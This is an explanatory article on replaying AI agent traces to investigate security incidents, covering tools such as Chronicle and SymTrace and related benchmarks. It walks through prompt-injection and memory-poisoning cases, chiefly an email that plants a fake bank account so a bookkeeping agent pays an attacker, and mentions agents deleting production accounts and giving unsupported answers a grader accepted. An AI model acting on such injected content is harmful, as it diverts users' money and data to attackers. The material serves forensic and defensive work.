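# Replaying AI agent traces to reconstruct security incidents

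## Agent traces, replay and ordinary log analysis

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and read their results. Companies let agents answer mail, write code and pay bills, and an agent with those powers can do real damage. An attacker may feed it malicious content, or may use their own agent to break into someone else's systems. Trace replay is a way to investigate such incidents by going back through the agent's trace, the ordered record of what it read, wrote and did. The investigator may just step through the trace on a screen, or may run part of the agent again. The method descends from digital forensics and from the record-and-replay tools that programmers use to debug software. It differs from both because a language model makes the decisions and can give different outputs for the same input.

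### How an agent run produces a trace

Each step of a run begins with a context, which is all the input the model receives. The agent's software assembles it from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and whatever has happened so far, then sends it to the model, which returns text. Some of that text may be a tool call, a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command, fetch a page or send a payment. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the software does, then adds the result (a web page, a confirmation number, an error message) to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call, or when the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

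The model normally carries nothing over from one call to the next. If it seems to remember the user's name at step 40, that is because the software put the name back into the context at step 40. So an investigator who has the full context for a step has nearly everything peculiar to that run that could have shaped the model's output. (Hosted services complicate this a little, since a provider may keep part of the conversation on its own servers or add instructions that the customer never sees.)

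A useful trace therefore has to record each exchange between the software and the world outside it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls the points of exchange boundaries, and includes model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, where the software picks the next step, because a second run can diverge from the first at these points. The traces in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contain each model request with its response and each tool call with its result, as well as the order of events, the dependencies between them, the task, the starting state and the configuration. Much less detailed records are also called traces. Some tools record only the names of the tool calls and how long each one took, which is nearly useless for finding a malicious email, though it is enough to find a slow step.

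A transcript is a trace in readable form, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. That reasoning is also model output, written before the model acted. It is often a good lead, but a model can write down a reason that had little to do with its choice.

Attackers can exploit the same loop because the model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as parts of one text, and the format doesn't force it to treat the page only as information. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page where an attacker has added small print instructing AI assistants to forward the user's latest invoices to an outside address, and the agent forwards them.

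In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious content in a store that the agent will read later, such as a file of notes it keeps between sessions. Suppose in March a web page leads an agent to save a note saying the user's landlord has a new bank account. In April the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The agent reads the note and sends the money to the attacker's account.

After a simple prompt injection, the malicious text and the harmful action are often a few steps apart in the same trace. In the rent case, the delay put them in separate traces. The April trace contains only the note, which looks like the agent's own work, so the investigator needs the March trace, or at least a history of the notes file, to get back to the web page. The web page is the compromise entry point, the place where malicious content first entered the agent application. The attack chain is the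 sequence of steps from that first input to the lost rent, and reconstructing an incident mostly means recovering this chain with as few gaps as possible.

### Ordinary log analysis

Investigators still need the routine they had for computer incidents long before agents existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard descriptions of it. Its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), also from NIST, covers incident handling more broadly and recommends the same core operations.

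Analysts first collect the records of an event, which are spread across the mail server, the firewall, the operating system, the application and perhaps an internet provider that will require a court order to release them. The 2006 guide recommends ranking these sources by their likely value, how soon the data will disappear and how much effort it takes to collect. Analysts then copy the data and check that the copy is faithful by comparing its message digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, with that of the original. Organisations can make collection easier by preparing for it, and the 2025 guidance recommends that they constantly transfer their logs to a few central servers.

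Raw records from different systems rarely share a format. One system may write times in UTC and another in local time, and a field called "user" in one log may be "account_id" in the next. Analysts normalise the records by converting every field to a common format with consistent labels, usually with software that NIST's older guide calls security event management. NIST warns that this conversion occasionally introduces errors or loses data, and that bulky material such as captured network packets may never reach the central system. Analysts should therefore keep the original logs and check the converted ones against them. They also have to filter out most of the records. In the guide's example, only five of the millions of records in the previous day's firewall log matter.

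The analyst next matches entries from different logs, mostly by time and identity. In a typical case, a network intrusion detector links a suspicious event to a machine, the machine's audit log links it to a user account, and a detector on the machine indicates what that account did. Many machines get a new network address from time to time, so the analyst often has to look up which machine held an address at the time of the event.

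After matching the records, the analyst can build a timeline. Under the 2025 guidance, investigators should determine the sequence of events, the assets and resources involved in each one, and the root cause. The 2006 guide gives an example in which someone sends a threatening email inside a company. A user account logs on to a desktop computer at 8:37 a.m. The email leaves that computer at 10:02, passes through three mail servers and waits on a fourth. The recipient logs on at 11:20 and downloads the message at 11:23, and its text matches a copy in the sender's Sent folder. Even so, NIST notes that the records identify only the account in use, not the person at the keyboard.

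### One payment in two records

Agents open a second hole of the same kind. Take an invented company whose bookkeeping agent pays supplier invoices, and which discovers one day that 18,400 euros went to an account the supplier has never owned. The payment service's log holds an entry like this:

`2026-03-03T09:14:07Z | svc-bookkeeping | create_payment | EUR 18400.00 | dest …2207 | accepted`

That gives the time, the account that made the request, the API call (a request from one program to another), the amount, the destination and the outcome. Ordinary log analysis can also show that the agent's service account had logged in a minute earlier, from its usual server, with a valid credential. It can show that the mail server had delivered eleven messages to the accounts inbox that morning, including one at 08:52 from an address resembling the supplier's.

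Nothing in these entries looks like a break-in, because the expected program made a permitted call from the expected machine. An investigator might well suspect the 08:52 message, but the logs are equally consistent with other explanations, such as a software bug, a stolen credential, or an employee having entered the wrong account in the supplier database the week before. NIST advises considering each plausible explanation and trying to prove or disprove it, but an investigator with only these logs would make little progress.

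The trace of the same run begins with the operator's instructions and the task, which is to pay the invoices due that week. The model's first output is a call to the mail tool. The result contains the full text of the 08:52 email, including a sentence announcing that the supplier has changed banks and asking for payment to the account ending 2207. In its next output the model writes that it will use the updated details, and it calls the payment tool with two arguments of its own choosing, 18,400 euros and the account ending 2207. The last entry is the payment service's confirmation. The account number appears nowhere in the trace before the email, so within this run the email is where it came in. (The example is invented but the type is not exotic: one of the six incidents on which Chawla and Koul test their system is an injection that substitutes a payout account.)

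An investigator can learn from the logs when the money left, under which credential, and whether other payments went to the same place. The trace can show what the agent had read by that point, where the account number first appeared, and whether the model passed the details on unchanged. It can also show that the agent paid without checking the supplier's registered bank details, if the agent had a tool for looking them up and the trace contains no call to it.

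Investigators still need the logs even when they have the trace. The trace contains what the payment tool reported to the agent, but only the bank's records can confirm that the money moved. The trace leaves out more when an agent runs a program. It holds the command and whatever the program printed, while the files the program changed and the connections it opened appear, if anywhere, in the operating system's logs. Neither record identifies the author of the email. The trace may also be unreliable, because the agent's own software usually writes it, and anyone who controls that software may be able to change what it writes.

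Cause is harder to establish from a trace. The trace shows that the model received the email shortly before the payment, and the copied account number makes it easy to infer that the email led to the payment. But suppose the email had only urged the agent to settle invoices quickly, and the agent had then skipped a check. The order of events would not show whether the agent would have skipped the check anyway, which is one reason to run the agent again instead of just reading the trace.

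### Four senses of replay

"Replay" can mean at least four different operations, and they support different conclusions. What separates them is how much actually runs.

| Sense | What executes | What is only read back |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing | Every step, in its original order |
| Full replay | The agent's software | Every model output and tool result |
| Cut-point replay | The agent's software and the chosen steps | The model outputs and tool results of all other steps |
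| Counterfactual replay | The run from the changed point onward | The model outputs and tool results before that point |

Playback is the oldest and safest form of replay. In 2006, NIST described network forensic tools that could replay captured traffic, from a single chat session to everything sent in a given period, at whatever speed the analyst chose. Paging through an agent's transcript is also playback, but with richer material than network traffic.

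In a full replay, the agent's software runs again, but each call to the model or a tool returns the recorded answer. In the payment case, the software would reach the payment step, receive the old confirmation, and continue without moving any money. This tests both the record and the software, because if the software makes a call that is not in the record, either the record has a gap or the investigator is running a different version of the program.

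In what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the investigator runs some steps live and takes the rest from the record. This is useful for testing whether a repair would have worked. The investigator can keep the model's recorded request to pay the account ending 2207, run a new version of the payment tool that compares account numbers with the supplier register, and see whether the tool refuses. Live steps have real effects, and a real payment tool would pay the attacker a second time, so Chawla and Koul advise pointing destructive tools at a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no harm.

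Counterfactual replay tests what caused an agent's behavior. The investigator restores the run up to a chosen point, changes one thing, and lets everything after it happen live. For example, the investigator might delete the sentence about the new bank account and see whom the agent pays. This works much like a cut-point replay with one long live stretch at the end. The main difference is that it tests an explanation rather than a fix. A single counterfactual run is weak evidence, because the agent might have behaved differently the second time with no change at all. When Luan and colleagues simply re-ran failed tasks, the same failure came back only 68% of the time. To show that the sentence was the cause, an investigator has to run the case repeatedly both with and without it and compare the results.

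### ReVirt, BackTracker and the hosted model

The idea of re-running an intrusion to study it is more than twenty years old. ReVirt, a research system from 2002, was motivated by two problems with ordinary logs. An intruder who took over the operating system could delete or forge them, and even accurate logs left out so much that analysts had to guess how a break-in had happened. ReVirt addressed the first problem by running the whole operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and logging from the layer beneath it, which an intruder inside the machine could not easily reach.

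ReVirt addressed the second problem by relying on the fact that most of what a processor does is deterministic. Given the same memory and the same instruction, the processor produces the same result, so the result doesn't need to be logged. ReVirt logged only the data arriving from outside (keystrokes, network messages, clock readings) and the exact instruction at which each interrupt occurred. Starting from a saved copy of the disk, it could then rerun the machine instruction by instruction and reach the same states. In one test it reproduced a session with 15 million system calls (requests from programs to the operating system) without any deviation. Logging slowed the machine by at most 8%, on top of the slowdown from running it virtually.

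An administrator could also stop a ReVirt replay partway, let the machine continue live, and inspect it with ordinary commands. The replay could not then resume, because the machine's state no longer matched the recording. Counterfactual replay likewise cannot return to the recording once it has diverged.

Even a perfect re-run of a whole computer leaves the analyst with an enormous amount to examine. BackTracker, a 2003 tool described in King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions*, narrows the search. The administrator chooses a detection point, such as a file that should not be there, and the tool searches the log backwards for whatever could have affected it. The log records dependencies. A process (a running program) depends on the files it reads and on the process that started it, and a file depends on the processes that write to it.

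Timing keeps the search manageable. Suppose that file X has the wrong contents at time 10. The tool ignores the events at times 8 and 7, which touched nothing relevant. At time 6 process C changed X, so the tool adds C to the graph and from then on considers only events that affected C before time 6. The search continues until it reaches the start of the log. King and Chen noticed an unfamiliar program running on a machine they had left exposed as bait. BackTracker traced the program through an unpacked download and a command shell to the web server the intruder had used to get in.

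The tool finds events that could have led to the detection point, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused it. The claim is even weaker for an agent, because a model's output potentially depends on its entire context. An investigator can trace a payment back to the model output that requested it, and from there to the context. But if the context at that step held thirty emails and a page of instructions, all of them could have affected the payment. The pruning that works well for files and processes is therefore little help at the step the investigator cares about.

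King and Chen also discuss a trade-off that applies to agent traces. Application logs are rich in meaning, but an intruder with enough privileges can disable them. Records of machine instructions can be complete, but people struggle to read them. BackTracker works at the level in between, the operating system. An agent trace is a kind of application log. It is the most readable record of the incident that anyone is likely to have, but an intruder with enough privileges can disable it, which is the weakness ReVirt was designed to avoid.

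ReVirt's method also fails for a more basic reason when the agent uses a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's servers. Recording inputs was enough for ReVirt because the investigator had the whole machine, which would respond to the same inputs in the same way. With a hosted model, the investigator has neither the model nor the hardware, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model before the investigation. Even an unchanged model may answer differently. Chawla and Koul note that the output is not exactly reproducible even when users set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, to zero. One reason is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how the server groups one customer's request with other people's.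 When two candidate words are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that word. ReVirt had a similar problem with computers whose processors share memory, and its designers left them out because replay would have required recording the fine-grained order of their memory operations. An investigator who holds the model's weights and controls the server can remove much of this variation, but few customers of a hosted service can do so.

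To replay an agent exactly, the logger has to record the model's outputs as well as its inputs. It treats those outputs as ReVirt treats keyboard input, as unpredictable external data that must be saved when it arrives. The agent's software can then run again exactly as before, provided that the log also covers its tools and anything else that varies, such as the clock. The replay reads the model's decisions from stored text instead of running the model again. It can therefore show precisely what the software did with the model's request to pay the account ending 2207, but it adds no information about why the model made the request. Investigating that requires calling a model again, and each answer will be a new sample.

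## Chronicle: replaying a run from its recorded inputs and outputs

Chronicle is open-source Python software that records an agent's model outputs and tool results and replays the run from them. Chawla and Koul, who described it in a September 2026 paper, built it for programmers who have to repair an agent after it has done damage. According to their conference talk, *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), programmers usually react to such an incident by first copying the prompt from the logs and sending it to the same model again. Often the agent then behaves perfectly ten times in a row, and the programmer learns almost nothing about the run that went wrong.

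### Boundaries, crossings and envelopes

A developer sets up Chronicle by marking functions in the agent's program. (A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an output.) Each marked function becomes a boundary. Every time the program passes through a boundary, which Chawla and Koul call a crossing, Chronicle saves an envelope with what went in and what came out. The envelope also has room for details such as the model version, the sampling settings and the version of the code. An agent that calls its model twice and its payment tool once leaves three envelopes. Simplified, the one for the payment might look like this:

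```
boundary:  create_payment, crossing 1
input:     amount 18400.00 EUR, account …2207
output:    accepted
metadata:  code version, time
```

Envelopes are immutable in the sense that Chronicle's own code doesn't edit them after writing them. Showing that nobody with access to the storage has edited them requires separate proof.

Chawla and Koul reject recording an agent through its network traffic because much of what an agent does, such as reading its memory or searching local files, never touches the network. Marking functions also preserves the meaning of each step, whereas a network recorder would save packets. However, Chronicle records only marked functions. An unmarked function leaves no envelope and runs again during a replay, so if it sends email, the replay sends the email again. According to AI Engineer's written version of the talk (2026), Chronicle's documentation still lists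 the capture of streamed output, where a model's text arrives piece by piece, as planned work.

Even a marked function can do things that its envelope doesn't record. The payment tool above takes an amount and an account and returns "accepted". If it also updates a ledger, the ledger entry is a side effect inside the boundary, and Chronicle doesn't save it.

While recording, Chronicle redacts sensitive values before it writes the envelope. Tisha Chawla's article of the same title explains that the order matters because an agent's inputs contain whatever users typed and the software retrieved. In most companies that includes customers' personal data, and redacting it later would mean storing it first. But the investigator can't recover a redacted value, and a replay can only serve what the store holds. In the payment case, the evidence is a bank account number that appears first in an email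 and then in a tool call. The investigator could still match the two if the redaction rule replaced each account number with its own consistent label, but not if it replaced every account number with the same row of asterisks.

A sample record in the same article looks more complete than it is. In it, a user asks an agent to clean up inactive accounts in "staging", a company's test environment. The software retrieves the correct instructions for staging, but the agent deletes accounts in production, the real system. Chawla concludes that the inputs were perfect and that the error arose inside the model, when other customers' requests on the same server changed which of two almost equally likely words it chose.

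The sample record doesn't support all of that. It identifies the retrieved instructions only by name, so an investigator can't use it to check whether their text mentioned production that day. The code that produces the record saves the operator's standing instructions only as a hash, another name for a message digest. A hash can show that something changed, but explaining the change requires the content, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a study of repeated agent runs at IBM. The record also has no information about other requests on the server. The near-tie is a reasonable guess about a mistake of this kind, but the record couldn't confirm it.

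### Matching crossings to envelopes

During a replay, Chronicle chooses which stored output to return at each crossing by counting how many times the program has reached that boundary. The first time the program reaches the boundary called `agent`, Chronicle returns the output from the first `agent` envelope, and the kth time it returns the output from the kth. Chawla and Koul write these addresses as `agent[1]`, `agent[2]` and so on. Because each boundary has its own count, adding a step under a new name doesn't shift the addresses of later steps, as it would if Chronicle numbered the whole run in one sequence.

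The counts can also show that a replay has diverged from the original run. This happens if the record holds two model calls and the program tries to make a third or finishes after one. This crude check can catch differences that don't show in the agent's final answer. In one of Khatchadourian's test cases, an agent handled the same trade record, which had a negative price, three times and decided to quarantine it each time. In the first run, it also called a tool that escalates the problem to a human. In the other two, it never called that tool, and it looked up earlier fixes three times instead of twice.

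Counting misses changes of order, though. Suppose the original program looked up the supplier's bank details and then paid, and a new version pays first and looks up the details afterwards. Each boundary still has one crossing, so the check passes, even though the lookup now comes too late to stop anything. Khatchadourian found that order and repetition vary a lot when agents run live. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled 50 synthetic compliance alerts three times each. It used the same set of tools all three times on every alert, but the same sequence of calls on only 22 of them. (The figures don't separate changes of order from changes in the number of calls, so a count check would catch some unknown share of the other 28.)

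The addresses also don't include the input. If the program now builds a different first context, perhaps because someone has changed the code that fetches mail, `agent[1]` still returns the model's old answer to the old email. An investigator can catch this by comparing the replay's inputs with those Chronicle saved in the envelopes.

Some other tools return a stored answer only if a hash of the whole request matches, so any changed request produces a visible miss. Many requests contain a timestamp or run number that changes each time, so their hashes never match. Chawla therefore recommends stripping such fields before hashing. Someone then has to decide which fields don't matter, which can be difficult because a field such as an invoice date might matter a great deal in a fraud case.

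Chronicle doesn't handle parallel calls, because its numbering depends on the order in which calls arrive. If the bookkeeping agent looks up two suppliers at the same moment, the request about supplier A might arrive first in the original run and the request about supplier B first in the replay. The program then gets A's bank details for its request about B, and B's for its request about A. The count check still passes because both runs made two lookups.

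### The payout-account injection, replayed twice

The payout-account injection in Chawla and Koul's benchmark follows the same pattern as the bookkeeping case, so this example can reuse that case's invented figures. It starts after the software has fetched the email and put it into the first context, which keeps the run to three steps. The model requests the payment, the tool makes it, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

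| Crossing | Original run | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | The model reads the email and requests 18,400 euros for the account ending 2207 | Chronicle returns the recorded request | Chronicle returns the recorded request |
| `create_payment[1]` | The tool pays and reports "accepted" | Chronicle returns "accepted" and no payment code runs | The repaired tool runs in a sandbox and refuses |
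| `agent[2]` | The model tells the user that the invoice is paid | Chronicle returns the same message | Chronicle returns the old message, or a live model writes a new one |

The full replay actually runs the agent's software between the crossings, so although the text was already in the trace, the investigator can now pause the program and look inside. They can see whether a bug altered the account number between the model's request and the payment tool. They can also see whether the program had a check that should have stopped the payment, and whether it skipped that check.

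Chawla and Koul answer a question like this in their talk, using an incident without an attacker. A user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock. The agent sells 1,000 shares at $190 each, for $190,000, and the broker's system reports success. They work backwards from the order. The order tool received a quantity of 1,000, which was already in the model's request one step earlier. So the model had used the dollar amount as the number of shares, and the tool had only carried out the request.

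A full replay reproduces the record and shows how the software handled the recorded answers, but it doesn't test the answers themselves. If someone had edited the first envelope so that the model seemed to request a different account, and had edited the payment envelope to match, the replay would run just as smoothly with the false account number. The investigator would need evidence from outside the trace, such as the bank's own entry, to find the discrepancy.

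A smooth replay also doesn't show whether the model would make the same request again. A model's answers can vary widely even under settings meant to make them identical. Chawla cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a thousand identical prompts to a small open model, run on ordinary serving software, produced 80 different answers. When the software was rewritten so that other requests on the server could not affect the arithmetic, all thousand prompts got the same answer, although one test took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which does call the model again, therefore reports how often the model repeats its recorded action instead of assuming that it will.

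The cut-point replay tests whether the new check against the supplier register would have stopped this payment. Chronicle returns the model's original bad request at `agent[1]`, so the test doesn't depend on fooling the model again. The investigator sees a refusal where the old run had a confirmation, and can check in the sandbox that no payment went out.

If Chronicle serves the last step, `agent[2]`, from the record, the user still gets a closing message that the invoice is paid, which is false in the new run. This does no harm if the test is only about the payment tool, and it saves a model call. To see how the agent would report a refusal, the investigator has to let a live model write the message, as Chawla and Koul do in their stock-order demonstration. The wording may then vary between runs.

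### Turning the incident into a regression test

Once the cut-point replay works, the company can keep it as a regression test, which programmers run after every code change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. The test consists of the recorded run, a choice of which steps to run live, and a condition the result must meet, in this case that the tool refuses the payment.

A test can't show whether a tool has been repaired if every step is stubbed, meaning replaced with its recorded answer, even though stubbing everything may seem safer and cheaper. The payment code never runs, so Chronicle returns the "accepted" that was recorded before the new check existed, whether that check works, has a bug or is missing altogether.

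Chawla and Koul measured this difference on the six incidents they had built themselves. On every one, the cut-point test failed with the faulty code, passed once the tool had a guard, and still passed after harmless changes to the code. They then deliberately made the guarded tools worse using mutation testing, in which a program makes many copies of the code with one small alteration in each, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted condition. A test "kills" an altered copy, or mutant, by failing when run on it. The cut-point tests killed 51 of 192 mutants, while tests that stubbed every boundary and checked for the same condition killed none.

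The tests killed only 51 of the 192 mutants, largely because no test built from these recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 survivors. Such a test can't detect a mutant that handles the recorded inputs exactly as the original code does. Suppose the guard refuses a payment if the account is not in the register or if the amount is above 50,000 euros, and a mutant raises that limit to 5 million. The change is dangerous, but the recorded request was for 18,400 euros to an unregistered account, so the mutant still refuses it.

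That leaves 82 mutants that some test could have killed, and the cut-point tests missed 31 of them. Since the tests caught every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through, those 31 must have changed something else, such as the wording of the refusal. So the tests were very good at detecting a return of the same incident, but much weaker as tests of the guard in general. A repair that refused only the account ending 2207 would also pass, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who used a different account. A careful tester would add variations of the recorded request with other accounts and amounts.

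The benchmark's other results are favourable but easy to overinterpret. Recording added 23 microseconds per crossing, which Chawla and Koul put at 0.008% of a model call, assuming a call takes 300 milliseconds. They simulated the model boundaries, so the benchmark never called a real model. This hardly matters for testing a guard, since a cut-point test replaces the model's answer with a stored one. It matters more for the claim that Chronicle can record working agents, whose contexts may run to many pages and whose answers may arrive in a stream. Full replay also gave bit-identical output in 20 repetitions. Because every answer in a full replay comes from a file, only the code between the boundaries can cause variation. The result therefore shows that this code had no stray source of randomness in the benchmark's programs, but a large commercial agent has many more places where randomness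 could enter.

This kind of test can't check some repairs. If the company had responded to the fraud by adding a warning about changed bank details to the agent's instructions, the recorded request couldn't show whether the warning worked, because the model produced that request before the warning was added. Chawla suggests running the new instructions live on the recorded context and having another model judge the result. She also recommends a few scheduled live calls to catch changes in the model itself, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name, and a test that never calls the model will still pass.

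### State that no envelope holds

A program also depends on things that don't pass through any marked function, such as the clock, a database or the random-number generator. Chronicle doesn't capture this hidden state. Suppose the bookkeeping software checks today's date to decide which invoices are due this week, and the developer never marked that check as a boundary. If an investigator replays the March run in June, the software finds nothing due and stops before it reaches the payment. In this case, the count check would at least detect the problem.

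Cut-point replay can fail in a way that is harder to notice. The repaired payment tool refuses the account ending 2207 because the supplier register lists a different account, but the tool reads the register as it stands on the day of the test. If the attacker had also tricked an employee into changing the register in March, and the company corrected it after discovering the fraud, the test would pass in June even though the repaired tool would have let the payment through in March. To test the repair against the actual incident, the investigator needs the register as it was at the time, perhaps from a backup.

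Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much hidden state can matter. They used AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps for things like phone messages, music and mail, where agents work by writing small programs. They took all 71 failed runs from a collection produced with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and executed the agent's recorded programs again in a fresh copy of the environment. In Chronicle's terms, the model's answers came from the record and all the tools ran live. A replay counted as a match if its printed outputs, database changes and automatic grading results all agreed with the original in two separate attempts.

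When replayed with their original declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the original mismatches were harmless. In 25 runs, the replay had stopped at a difference in the expiry time of a login token, a temporary pass that an app issues after a user logs in. When the remaining steps ran anyway, 24 of those runs ended with the right database changes and grade, and the other could not finish within its computing limits.

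Four other mismatches are more worrying for an investigator. In these, every printed output and the grader's results matched the original, but rows in the phone app's database differed, including in the fields that hold password-reset codes. Anyone comparing only what the tools returned, which is what an envelope contains, would have accepted all four as exact replays.

Two reconstructions can have a hidden difference even when their databases match. Liu and Lu rebuilt one 65-step run with and without the resets, and the two reconstructions had the same outputs, database contents and grades. They then had each one make the same additional request, for a password-reset code. Both returned the same success message but wrote different data to the databases, because their random-number generators had reached different points. Setting both generators to the same value just before the request removed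 the difference. Developers can prevent some of these differences by putting the clock, the random numbers and important database reads behind boundaries of their own, so that Chronicle records them like any other answer, but they have to do this before the incident.

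## SymTrace: re-running an incident with one step changed

An investigator has to call the model again to find out whether the bookkeeping agent would have paid the wrong account if the email had been worded differently. SymTrace, which Luan and colleagues described in August 2026, restarts a recorded run, replays it from the record up to a chosen model call, changes the input to that call, and runs everything afterwards live. Luan and colleagues built it to study how teams of cooperating agents fail at ordinary web tasks, so their data includes no attacker. The procedure would suit a security incident just as well, but their experiments show how easily a re-run that succeeds by chance can be mistaken for an explanation of the failure.

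### Recording and restarting a run

During the original run, SymTrace copies every exchange between the agent and its models and tools, a process Luan and colleagues call boundary logging. This doesn't interfere with the agent, because every request still goes to the real model or tool.

In the next stage, trace construction, SymTrace arranges the events in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the second used data from the first or ran because of it. The graph doesn't always fix a single order. For example, two supplier lookups that don't depend on each other could have happened in either order, so SymTrace also saves the actual order. It then packs the graph, the order, the logged exchanges, the task, the starting state and the configuration into a replay bundle.

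In replay mode, the agent's own software starts again from the beginning. Whenever the software makes a model or tool call, SymTrace compares the request's position and content with those of the next recorded request. If both match, SymTrace returns the recorded result. Otherwise, it stops and reports the first difference. This check is stricter than Chronicle's method of counting crossings, which ignores request content.

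At the target call, SymTrace adds a repair instruction to the request, sends the request to a live model and stops using the record. In the payout case, the target would be the first model call that reads the email. An investigator would probably want to remove something from that request rather than add to it, but the process is the same.

The replayed part restores what the agent saw, but not the changes it made to the outside world. Suppose the agent created a supplier entry at step 4 and looked it up at step 9. If the replay goes live at step 9, the agent's replayed history will show that the entry exists, but the database won't contain it. Someone has to reset or restore the database separately. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't exclude such cases from their experiments.

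### What happened to 536 failures

Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks each, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. All the runs used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fast hosted model, at temperature zero. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed run at which someone could have corrected the error.

Resuming at the marked step with SymTrace reproduced the same failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full restarts. The share of failures that recurred in all three attempts rose from 41% to 52%. The replayed history was exact in every case, so the remaining variation came from the live part or from the grading. Language models judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 judgments found five clear mistakes, all of them missed reproductions. In one case, the agent received an identical history three times and gave three different unsupported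 answers without first calling a tool. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests.

Holding the history fixed helped most when SymTrace could reuse many events. In 381 of the 536 cases, it could reuse only two or three, and the gain over a full restart was about 10 percentage points. With nine or more, the gain was 26 points. An investigator may therefore do better than the average result suggests if the harmful action came late in a long run.

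The same researchers also tested ways of repairing the failures. Up to three plain restarts produced an accepted answer for 6.9% of them. The rate was 4.3% when the agent was shown its old answer and asked to reflect, and 3.7% when a critic's advice was added, so feedback did no better than restarting. Luan and colleagues also re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

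The grader accepted some answers even though the original problem remained. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original agent failed because it couldn't extract the weather data. After a restart, an agent still lacked the data but answered 30%, and the grader accepted this even though the agent admitted that it had relied on general historical patterns.

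SymTrace's targeted repair did much better, fixing 20% of the failures with one attempt each. It uses rules to find visible symptoms, such as a repeated action or an error that the agent ignored, and a language model to confirm them. It then resumes the run at the suspicious step with a message describing the problem. A generic instruction to re-check the step repaired 3.7% of the failures when given at a random step and 1.3% when given at the last step. The combination of choosing the step and describing the problem therefore helps, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it didn't test the generic message at the suspicious step. It also didn't test resuming from that step with no message, which would have shown how often the agent recovers from there by chance.

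### Repairs compared with unchanged re-runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier debugging system that also tests its guesses by running them, lacks the same control. A language model reads a failed run, guesses what went wrong and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from a saved checkpoint, three times for each edit. The guess counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed.

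On 99 edited attempts at general research questions, DoVer validated 16 guesses, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't or didn't follow the new instruction. A refutation could be useful. In one case the model had blamed an agent for not finding a file that it had already opened, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. Across the four task sets, the share of edited runs that succeeded ranged from 17.6% on the hardest web tasks to 49% on GSMPlus, a set of maths problems.

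Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) make a comparison in *MASIF* that helps gauge how much of that 49% was luck. They restored failed runs at suspected errors and continued each one both with the original step and with a corrected step. For four of their seven settings, the table shows the share of failed runs that then succeeded.

| Agent system and task set | Original step | Corrected step | Gain in points (95% interval) |
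|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench maths | 28.0% | 51.0% | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus maths | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA research questions | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |

DoVer's 49% came from MathChat on GSMPlus, where re-running the failures unchanged rescued 42% of them in this later study. Luck could therefore account for most of DoVer's result, though its share may be smaller because the two studies used different models. Requiring two successes in three runs doesn't help much, since an agent with a 42% chance of recovering on each run would pass 38% of the time even if the edit did nothing. DoVer's results on GAIA look less likely to be due to luck, because unchanged runs of the same agent system hardly ever recovered there.

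Some methods make a lucky result even more likely. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and attributes the failure to that step if any of them rescues the run. If an agent recovers by luck 10% of the time, at least one of five tries will rescue the run 41% of the time.

REFLECT goes further than DoVer by using the re-run's result to revise its estimate of which step was wrong. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *REFLECT* that, on all four of their benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model. They also ran controls that replaced the repair with a dummy message or applied a repair at the wrong step. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2. Some of the difference between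 the repairs and the controls could therefore come from the temperature.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models diagnose a failed agent, gives the cleanest comparison between repairing a failed run and getting lucky on a rerun. Canale and Soulis used a simulated retailer's back office whose tools always respond in the same way, and they checked each restored run byte for byte. The diagnosing model chose a step and supplied one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own old action, and the score was the difference in success rates. They kept only the 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered unaided (3.5% of the time on average). The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, which means that changing one action rescued about half of the runs.

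But a repair can succeed at a different step from the one where the trouble started, as Canale and Soulis point out. A reminder to check the supplier register might stop the fraudulent payment every time, even though the attack began with an email. Ma and colleagues also found failures that any one of several edits could repair. To find out what led to the payment, an investigator should remove the suspected cause and check whether the payment still happens.

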